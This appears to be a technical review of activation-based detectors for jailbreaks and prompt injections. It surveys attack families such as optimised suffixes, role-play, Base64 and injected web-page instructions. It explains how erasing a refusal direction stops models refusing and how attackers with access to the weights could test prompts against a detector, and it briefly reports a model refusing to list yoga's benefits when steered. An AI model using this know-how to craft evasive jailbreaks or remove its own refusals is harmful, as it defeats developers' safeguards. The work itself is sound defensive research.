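# Detecting Jailbreaks and Other Adversarial Prompts with Concept Directions in a Language Model's Activations

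## Adversarial prompts, activations and concept directions

Developers train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. One way to detect jailbreaks is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, rather than the prompt's wording. Prompts that carry a concept, such as harmful intent, tend to produce different activations from prompts that lack it, and researchers can summarise the difference as a direction in activation space, called a concept direction. A detector measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along this direction and flags the prompt if the value passes a threshold.

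### Kinds of prompt and families of attack

A benign prompt is a request that the detector should let through, whatever its wording. Examples are a question about the benefits of yoga and a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process, even though the word "kill" sets off crude filters. A harmful prompt is a plain request for harmful content, such as a defamatory article about a politician. A jailbreak prompt is the same request written in a form meant to make the model comply, such as a scene in a play about a newspaper editor who never turns down an assignment.

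In a prompt injection, the attack comes from a third party rather than the user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page where a third party has planted an instruction telling the model to recommend a particular brand of kettle. Such an instruction need not be harmful, so a detector that checks only for harmful content may miss it. The term "adversarial prompt" covers jailbreaks, injections and any other input built to make a model act against the intent of its developer or user.

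Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, sort jailbreaks into five families, which recur in tests of detectors:

- People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play, and share them online ("in-the-wild" prompts).
- Search algorithms such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) produce optimised suffixes, strings of mostly unreadable text that follow the request.
- Other attacks, among them AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, have a second language model rewrite the prompt.
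- DrAttack splits a request into innocuous-looking parts, and Puzzler only hints at it.
- The last family translates the request into a language that the model knows poorly, such as Zulu, or encodes it, for example in Base64.

An attack's success depends heavily on the target model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on a test set of 159 harmful requests, GCG succeeded 79.5% of the time against Qwen 7B and 34.5% against Llama-2 7B. Hand-written jailbreaks succeeded 28.4% and 0.1% of the time, respectively. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, adds that attacks can have a low success rate because the model failed to carry out the disguised request, not because it is safe. A collection of "jailbreak prompts" may therefore contain many that don't work on the model being tested. The review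 also covers attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation, which fall outside the five families above.

### Reading the text or reading the activations

Hong and colleagues divide detection methods by whether they observe the input text, the output text or the model's inner state. Meta fine-tuned the Llama Guard language models, for instance, to recognise harmful content in text. A perplexity filter is simpler and flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as most optimised suffixes. Such filters can screen prompts for any chat model, including one that the filter's owner can access only through a company's interface.

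These filters can fail because they may interpret a prompt differently from the chat model. Encodings, translations and code words exploit this by expressing a request in a form that a large model can interpret but a surface filter doesn't recognise. A detector that uses the chat model's activations avoids part of this problem. If the model has decoded a request well enough to answer it, its activations must contain some information about the content, though a simple detector may not be able to pick it up. The detector also adds little computation, since the model produces the activations anyway.

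Detecting adversarial prompts with a concept direction requires access to the model's activations. Security researchers call an attacker "black-box" if the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, "gray-box" if the attacker also sees limited extra signals such as token probabilities, and "white-box" if the attacker has the model's parameters. Defenders' access varies in the same way. A company that serves its own model can read the activations, and so can anyone who runs a model with open weights, but a customer who sends text to someone else's model cannot. A direction is also specific to the model whose activations it came from, so each new model needs its own. White-box access also helps a detector-aware attacker, who knows the detector and tries to avoid it, because the attacker can use the same activations to check whether a prompt would pass.

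### Tokens, layers and the last token

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the models at issue here the list usually has a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to what is already there. This running vector is the token's residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation. In the notation of Arditi and colleagues, with $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, a layer does the following:

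$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

In each layer, attention first brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. A small network called an MLP then transforms each vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts a token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

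The subscript $1{:}i$ indicates that the activation at token $i$ depends only on that token and those before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from this activation. For these reasons, most detectors use the last token's activation. In a chat model, the last token is usually part of a fixed template that marks the end of the user's text, so it is the same for every prompt, and any difference in its activation comes from the tokens before it.

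### From striped zebras to refusal

The method began with images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), where Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. They collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, recorded the network's activations for both at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector" for stripes. They could then check whether moving the activations along this vector raised the network's score for "zebra". For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.

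An appendix to the same paper describes an early version of the detector. Kim and colleagues altered images so that the network wrongly labelled them as zebras, and found that the concept scores of these images were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They suggested that this difference could trigger an "alert" for adversarial inputs, but doubted that it would be enough for a defence.

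Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the idea to many concepts in language models, including honesty and emotion. For harmfulness, they ran 64 harmful requests and 64 benign ones through the chat model Vicuna-13B and computed a direction from the differences in its activations. The direction classified new harmful and harmless requests with over 90% accuracy. They then added either a hand-written jailbreak, which got past the model's refusals about half the time, or an optimised suffix, which nearly always did. Accuracy stayed above 90%. The model was complying with requests that could still be identified as harmful from its activations, which is the main reason to think that a detector of this kind could work. However, the test covered only one model and two attack strings, and its benign requests came from ordinary chat.

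Arditi and colleagues showed the following year that such a direction can control a model's behaviour. They took 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and, in each, subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. Erasing the resulting direction from the activations made the models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

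A contrast set is two groups of prompts chosen to differ in one concept, and a concept direction is the direction computed from their activations. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction. It is called a "refusal direction" where researchers have shown, as Arditi and colleagues did, that changing activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Comparing jailbreak prompts with the plain harmful requests inside them gives a jailbreak direction, which Zhang and colleagues combine with a harmfulness direction. A probe is any small classifier trained on activations.

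*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later revisions to this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, at the end of the user's instruction, from a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. The causal finding has still held up. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a test on eight models in which inserted wording had increased refusals. Subtracting each model's own direction removed between 41% and 92% of the increase, while random directions of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

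### The linear representation hypothesis and its limits

The use of concept directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and observe that much of this literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false; some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported but does not establish whether harmfulness is one of them in a given model.

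Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim can be tested only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when classifying the same discs as "mine" or "yours".

The more practical danger for a detector is that a direction can separate two sets of prompts without representing the concept it is named after. If every harmful prompt in a contrast set is a command and every benign one is a question, the direction may well track grammar. Separating the training prompts is very weak evidence that a direction represents the intended concept, because in a space of several thousand dimensions a flat boundary can almost always split a hundred or so examples, however they are labeled. Kim and colleagues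 pointed out that even a random set of images yields a concept vector, so they retrained each vector, typically 500 times against fresh random images, and kept only those that gave consistent results.

A vector can also mix concepts. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this entanglement, and inconsistency between layers, as general properties of concept activation vectors. Zou and colleagues found something similar in language, where their indicator for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Arditi and colleagues have strong causal evidence for the refusal direction, but they acknowledge that its meaning is unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

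A probe can show that activations contain information about a concept, but only an intervention can show that the model's behaviour depends on that information. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gave the most accurate direction, but pushing activations along it changed the model's output little or not at all. A detector can use such a direction if nobody is trying to evade it. The direction looks riskier against an attacker who knows about the detector, because the attacker may be able to shift the activations along it and still get the harmful answer.

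### Measuring a detector on ten prompts

Suppose a detector scores each prompt from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts, and someone tests it on five adversarial and five benign prompts.

| Prompts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Benign | 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags four of the five adversarial prompts, a detection rate of 80%, and one of the five benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates. At 0.68 the detector flags no benign prompts but only 60% of the adversarial ones, while at 0.25 it flags every adversarial prompt and 40% of the benign ones. Some papers instead report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged prompts that are adversarial. At 0.5, four of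 the five flagged prompts are adversarial, so both quantities are 80% and so is F1.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The ten prompts make 25 such pairs. The three highest adversarial scores are above all five benign scores, 0.60 is above four of them, and 0.30 is above three. The adversarial prompt therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of adversarial prompts at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, which is where a service with mostly benign users would want to run them.

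## Choosing the prompts to contrast

A concept direction measures whatever differs between the two groups of texts used to compute it, and the concept's name specifies only one of those groups. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) illustrates this with calm. Comparing calm texts with texts about many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, gives a direction that largely tracks how pleasant a feeling is. Comparing calm texts with anxious ones gives a direction for calm against anxiety. Both directions would be labeled "calm", but they would probably rank a text about wild excitement quite differently.

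Any other systematic difference between the groups also enters the direction. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common examples. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect of format when they used the model's output matrix to find which words each of their directions favours. In Mistral-7B, the direction built by contrasting plain harmful requests with benign ones favoured "caution" and "warning". When they replaced the harmful requests with jailbreaks encoded in Base64, the top words included "unfortunately", which fits a refusal, but also "decode" and "base". The benign prompts were in ordinary English, so the encoding separated the groups as reliably as the harmful content did. A harmless message in Base64 would probably score high on this direction too.

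### Harmful against harmless requests

Most detectors start by contrasting plain harmful requests with harmless ones, usually from separate collections. Zhang and colleagues, for example, took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and harmful ones from AdvBench and Hex-PHI. This contrast needs no examples of attacks, so a detector built on it can in principle catch a new jailbreak, as long as the harm still shows in the activations.

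Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones also leaves it unclear whether the resulting direction represents harm or refusal, because chat models refuse most plain harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by collecting harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2) and read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it.

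At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless ones. They then used cosine similarity to check which average the exceptions were closer to. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Exception | Closer to, at the end of the request | Closer to, at the end of the template |
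|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Removing the template tokens also lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench requests, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

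Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could make Llama 3 refuse them, so the researchers needed another test to tell whether the directions do different things. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, the model began to answer "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally kept answering "No" when they added the refusal direction. On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, at least in these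 fairly small models.

A detector should distinguish harmfulness from refusal because a successful jailbreak has, by definition, overcome refusal, so a detector that measures refusal may be relying on a signal the attack has suppressed. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that measures harmfulness at the end of the request, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and tested it on jailbreaks that had worked. It caught 91–100% of those with optimised suffixes. It caught all of the jailbreak templates on the two Llama models but only 53.5% on Qwen2. It did worst on harmful requests rephrased in persuasive language, catching between 41.6% (Llama 2) and 75% (Qwen2). It also wrongly flagged between 0% and 21.5% of the harmless requests that the models had refused.

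Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike, so a contrast set for harmfulness should cover every category that the detector is meant to catch. If activations are read at the end of the request, the token there varies from prompt to prompt. When the prompts in one collection end with a full stop and those in the other don't, the direction can partly encode this difference in punctuation.

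### The same request with and without the jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, assembled 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests to compute jailbreak directions in four chat models. For each type that worked well on a given model, they subtracted the activation of the plain request from that of its jailbreak version and averaged the differences. Both prompts contain the same request, so its topic and harmfulness should largely cancel, leaving what the attack added.

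Ball and colleagues found that the differences clustered by type of jailbreak, though the types' average directions overlapped, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of this overlap may be trivial, since most jailbreaks lengthen the prompt and surround the request with other text. But some of it affects whether the model complies. The researchers took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted one type's direction at a time from the activations, testing it on its own type and on the others. Average success fell from 100% to below 14% for every direction on every model, while subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57–71%.

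This contrast can pick up signs of an attack even when the harmful content is well disguised. But it requires examples of attacks, and the resulting direction doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful, because the requests in both groups are. A novelist's request for help with a villain's dialogue might move the activations in much the same way as a role-play jailbreak. This is a reason to combine the direction with one for harmfulness, as Zhang and colleagues do.

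### Attacks that worked against attacks that failed

The contrast can also depend on the model's response. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods and ran them on five chat models. An automatic grader marked an attempt as a success if the answer fulfilled the harmful request. They trained probes on equal numbers of successes and failures to predict success from the activations at the prompt's last token.

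Contrasting successful with failed attacks is close to contrasting answered with refused prompts. But the grader also counted vague or incoherent answers as failures, so a "failed" prompt may be one that the model tried and failed to carry out. The number of successful prompts also depends on the model. The median attack worked 26% of the time on Ministral 8B and 2% on Llama 3.2 3B.

When the training data included every type of attack, the probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy on three of the models and at least 70% on Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the omitted attack was typically under 70%, and often no better than guessing, although it fell less on Ministral. They conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt.

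A probe of this kind could help a developer find out which attacks a model is vulnerable to. It is less suitable for flagging adversarial prompts in general, because it learns to give failed attacks a low score, and a service may want to detect those too. The training set also has no benign prompts, so we can't infer from the probe's accuracy how it would score them.

### Before and after the untrusted text

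Prompt injection calls for a different contrast because the injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, compare the model's activations before and after it reads the untrusted text. Their method, TaskTracker, first gives the model the user's task alone, such as a question about a web page, and records the last token's activation $a$. It then gives the model the task together with the page and records the activation again. The detector uses the difference:

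$$\Delta = a(\text{task and text}) - a(\text{task alone})$$

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's task, so the detector doesn't need a list of permitted tasks. Both runs use a template that instructs the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, which is meant to make the current task clearer in the last activation. The researchers later found that this template may not be necessary.

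Clean text changes the activation too, so the method needs a second contrast. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish the changes caused by clean text from those caused by text with an inserted instruction. The text consisted of paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and the inserted instructions were ordinary tasks and trivia questions. They deliberately reserved jailbreaks and malicious instructions for the test data. At the best layer, the AUROC on the test data was above 0.99 for each of six models. In another version of the detector, the signal was about as strong when the model did not follow the inserted instruction as when it did, so the method avoids the dependence on an attack's success that limits the probes of Kirch and colleagues.

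The researchers also checked their own contrast for shortcuts. Inserting an instruction makes a text longer, so they added documents of several paragraphs to the test data to make length a less reliable cue. In another test, they rewrote the clean texts to contain the same questions as the poisoned ones, phrased as part of the prose. A poisoned text might tell the model to name the capital of France, while its clean counterpart says that the reader may be wondering what the capital is and gives the answer.

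This reduced the AUROC at layer 7 of Phi-3 3.8B from 0.999 to 0.577, not far above chance, but the AUROC at layer 23 was still 0.997. Layer 7 had apparently been detecting whether the text contained a question, and only layer 23 distinguished a question in the prose from an instruction to the model. The main test set could not reveal this, because layer 7 scored 0.997 on it.

The contrast between text with and without instructions also makes no allowance for legitimate instructions. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and gets back "simplify complex sentences", which serves the user's task. They built a benchmark that includes such instructions and retrained the activation-difference method on it, with the legitimate instructions labelled as benign, but this did not fix the problem. For injections in tool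 responses, the method had a false-positive rate of 1% to 37%, depending on the domain, and missed 10% to 39% of the attacks. Their own detector, which uses the model's attention patterns, had error rates of at most 1%, though on a synthetic benchmark that they had designed themselves.

### Matched and random pairs

Ideally, the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ in a single word. Many published pairs differ in much more than the concept. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about how the quarter went, so the medium and the audience change along with the tone.

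Zhang and colleagues pair harmful and benign prompts at random. They accept that ideal pairs would vary in only one concept, but consider such pairs very hard to obtain from real datasets, and cite their detection results as evidence that random pairs are sufficient. If the direction is the average difference between the groups, the pairing itself makes no difference. With $a_i$ for the activations of one group, $b_i$ for those of the other, and $\pi$ for any way of pairing them up,

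$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\big) = \bar{a} - \bar{b}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the group averages. (Zhang and colleagues use the main axis of the pair differences instead of their average, so their result does depend somewhat on the pairing.)

Matching helps because it changes which texts are in the groups. With random pairing, a harmful request about banking might be paired with a text about cooking, but accidental differences like this tend to cancel as the groups grow. Adding prompts does not remove a consistent difference between the collections, such as one containing commands and the other questions, because it points the same way in every pair. Writing each text to match its counterpart reduces both kinds of difference.

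For their harmfulness direction, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of the words and the sentence structure. *Disentangling Steering Vectors (2026)* describes an alternative that requires no rewriting, which pairs each activation from one group with its nearest neighbour in the other. This should remove some differences in topic, but the pairs can only come from the texts available. If one group is entirely in Base64 and the other in plain English, every pair will still differ in format.

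### Matched stories for 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov and colleagues automated the writing of matched texts for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite. The pairs fall into 148 classes, including honesty and deception, patterns of prompt attack, and jailbreak personas. The only human input for each pair is a description of one or two sentences. For example, the description for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system for credit.

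A language model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and plot. Most stories are 200 to 400 words long. For each pair of concepts, the researchers combined five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models, which gives 1,000 stories per side. The full collection has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500 to generate.

They ran the stories through six models of 8 or 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens after the first 50. To get the direction, they took the average for one side and subtracted the average for the other. To find out how many stories this requires, they built directions from samples of different sizes and measured how well each direction separated new stories and how closely two independently built directions agreed.

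| Stories per side | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

The ranges cover three models. With eight stories, a direction already separates new stories well, but a second set of eight gives a substantially different direction because each direction is the true difference plus noise from the particular stories in the sample. This noise is unrelated to the concept, so it blurs the scores of new stories but affects both sides about equally.

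A rough calculation fits the measurements. If the noise in the two directions is independent, a cosine of 0.43 between them implies that each has a cosine of about 0.66 (the square root of 0.43) with the true direction. Averaging over 16 times as many stories should reduce the variance of the noise by a factor of 16, which predicts a cosine of 0.91–0.93 between the two directions at 128 stories, as the researchers found.

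The same calculation predicts about 0.98 for 500 stories per side, but Scherbakov and colleagues measured 0.994–0.995. For that test they kept each story with its matched opposite, whereas for the smaller samples they had drawn the two sides independently. Matching probably explains much of the gap, and if so, it helped about as much as using four times as many stories would have.

Separating the two groups well therefore takes far fewer prompts than finding a stable direction. A high AUROC from a dozen prompts per side shows that the groups differ, but a different dozen might yield a direction that scores unfamiliar inputs differently. The exact numbers may not carry over to detectors, since a story's activation is averaged over hundreds of tokens, while most detectors use the activation at a single token of a much shorter prompt.

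Some concepts also need more texts than others. Directions converged more slowly the more similar the two sides' vocabulary was. Truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation were among the slowest 5% in every model. A direction that stabilises quickly may therefore do so partly because certain words reveal which side a text belongs to.

A stable direction can still reflect the source of the texts. Scherbakov and colleagues built directions from stories written by one of two models and tested them on the other model's stories. The median AUROC was 0.993–0.998, but the directions from the two models had a median cosine of only about 0.87. Directions from two random halves of the collection agreed much more closely, although each half had only as many stories as each model wrote. The directions therefore depended partly on which model wrote the stories, despite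 the careful matching, and this was barely visible in the AUROC.

The format used to present a story had a smaller effect. In Qwen3-8B, presenting the same stories as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's answer gave similar directions, with average cosines between them of about 0.95 or more. The directions for concepts about the manner of a response, such as verbosity, changed most, while the direction for comforting versus tormenting hardly changed.

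To test whether the directions work outside the stories, the researchers searched 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for each concept. They took the highest-scoring texts, up to 128 for each side of a pair, and had another language model judge whether the marked words expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each model family, and at least 920 had 64 or more. Safety-related attacks and specialised code behaviours had the fewest confirmed examples. Adding the directions to the activations also shifted the models' answers towards the intended concepts.

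These results show that the directions respond to their concepts in natural text. A detector must also give low scores to texts that lack the concept, but the search looked only at the top of the ranking, so the results don't give a false-positive rate. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a related concept with a similar direction.

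## Computing a direction, a score and a threshold

Given two groups of prompts, building a detector takes five steps:

1. Run every prompt through the model and record its activations.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, which leaves one activation vector $a(x)$ for each prompt $x$.
3. Compute a direction $v$ from the activations of the two groups. The simplest choice is the average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the benign ones, $v = \mu_h - \mu_b$.
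4. Score a new prompt by how far its activation lies along the direction, for example with $s(x) = v^\top a(x)$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.
5. Set a threshold $T$ using prompts that played no part in step 3, and flag $x$ if $s(x) > T$.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers usually choose a layer in the middle of the model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used cross-validation to choose layers in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They divided the training texts into five parts, computed a direction from four of them and measured its AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for whether a situation has high stakes. For deception,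 the choice among layers 11 to 20 hardly mattered, since the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every one of them.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fixed the layer in advance, at about 44% of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths in each of three models, the AUROC at their layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best. Zhang and colleagues pick the layer where harmful and benign activations have the lowest average cosine similarity.

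An intervention can show which token to read, as well as which layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They replaced the activation at one token and layer with the activation from the same statement about Toronto, and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "TRUE". The replacement had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the whole prompt, where the activation already encodes the answer. They took their directions from the end of the statement, where the activation seems to summarise it. They used the full stop rather than the last word because activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false.

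Averaging the scores of all the tokens in the relevant text sometimes works better than scoring only the last token. Bajwa and Poesio compared the two methods on real conversations labelled by stakes. Averaging gave an AUROC of 0.774 with logistic regression and 0.737 with a difference of means, while the last token gave about 0.69 with either. On sycophantic replies the last token did better, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final words. Averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. If a web page of 1,000 tokens contains an injected instruction of 20 tokens, the instruction makes up only 2% of the tokens averaged, although later tokens may also carry some trace of it.

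The stakes result may not transfer to most jailbreak detectors, which read the end of the template. Bajwa and Poesio removed the template tokens from those texts, so their "last token" was the last token of the conversation itself.

### Four ways to compute the direction

**Difference of means.** The vector $m = \mu_h - \mu_b$ needs no fitting and has no settings to tune. Of all unit vectors, the one along $m$ puts the two group averages furthest apart. This method doesn't account for the spread within each group, which also affects how well a score separates the groups.

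**Leading singular vector.** Zhang and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a benign one, subtract the activations, and stack the $N$ differences $d_i$ as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's leading singular vector is the $v$ of length 1 that maximises the sum of $(v^\top d_i)^2$. Dividing this sum by $N$ splits it into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v^\top d_i)^2 = (v^\top m)^2 + v^\top C\, v$$

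Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the differences across pairs. With the first term alone, the singular vector would point along the difference of means. The second term is large along any direction in which the differences vary widely, even if that variation is unrelated to harm. With random pairs, $C$ is about the sum of the two groups' covariance matrices. The singular vector is therefore close to the difference of means when the groups lie far apart, but moves towards the direction of greatest scatter when they don't. Matching the pairs by topic should reduce this shift, because whatever the two prompts share cancels in $d_i$. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so a user has to choose the sign that gives harmful prompts higher scores.

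**Difference of means corrected for covariance.** A direction $w$ separates the groups well if the gap between their average scores is large compared with the scatter within each group. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within the groups, this means maximising

$$\frac{(w^\top m)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto m$, so the best direction is $w = \Sigma^{-1} m$. Statisticians have used this method, linear discriminant analysis, since the 1930s. If the entries of the activation are uncorrelated, the method divides each entry of $m$ by the variance of the corresponding activation entry, so noisy entries count for less. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

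In practice $\Sigma$ has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions. An estimate from fewer prompts than that has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} m$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ brings back the plain difference of means, and a small one applies most of the correction.

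**Logistic regression.** This probe estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w^\top a + b)})$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights. At the optimum, the direction satisfies

$$w = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, a(x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. Each prompt thus contributes in proportion to the probe's error on it. Under a strong penalty, every $p_i$ stays near one half, all prompts count about equally, and for groups of equal size $w$ points along the difference of means. Under a weak penalty, the prompts that the probe classifies confidently drop out and the direction depends on those nearest the boundary.

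Marks and Tegmark criticise logistic regression because it can tilt away from the truth direction. If an unrelated feature lies along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, it interferes with the truth score, and logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce the interference. The tilt helps on similar data, but the tilted direction is no longer the best estimate of the truth direction. The covariance correction tilts in the same way, and Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods agree given unlimited data and groups with equal covariance. They apply the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, and otherwise use the plain difference of means.

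### One prompt, two verdicts

A small example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose an activation has only two entries. The benign mean is $(0, 0)$ and the harmful mean is $(2, 1)$. In both groups, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. A new prompt has the activation $(1.8, -0.2)$.

The difference of means is $(2, 1)$, or $(0.894, 0.447)$ when scaled to length 1. The prompt's score is $0.894 \times 1.8 - 0.447 \times 0.2 = 1.52$. The two group means score 0 and 2.24, so a threshold halfway between them is 1.12. The detector flags the prompt because its score is above this threshold.

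The corrected direction is $(2/1,\ 1/0.25) = (2, 4)$. The prompt now scores $2 \times 1.8 - 4 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The group means score 0 and 8, so the halfway threshold is 4. The prompt passes because its score is below the threshold.

The verdicts differ because of the second entry, which varies little within either group. The prompt's second entry is 2.4 standard deviations below the harmful mean but only 0.4 below the benign mean. Its first entry is closer to the harmful mean (0.2 standard deviations away) than to the benign mean (1.8 away), but this is weaker evidence. If both groups are normally distributed, such an activation is about 3.3 times as likely under the benign distribution as under the harmful one, so the corrected direction gives the better verdict.

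The table also includes the singular vector for a large number of random pairs and a partial correction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance, 0.625. The AUROC values are calculated assuming normal distributions.

| Method | Direction | Prompt's score | Halfway threshold | Verdict | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vector | (0.93, 0.36) | 1.61 | 1.11 | Flag | 0.951 |
| Difference of means | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.52 | 1.12 | Flag | 0.957 |
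| Partial correction | (1.23, 1.14) | 1.99 | 1.80 | Flag | 0.970 |
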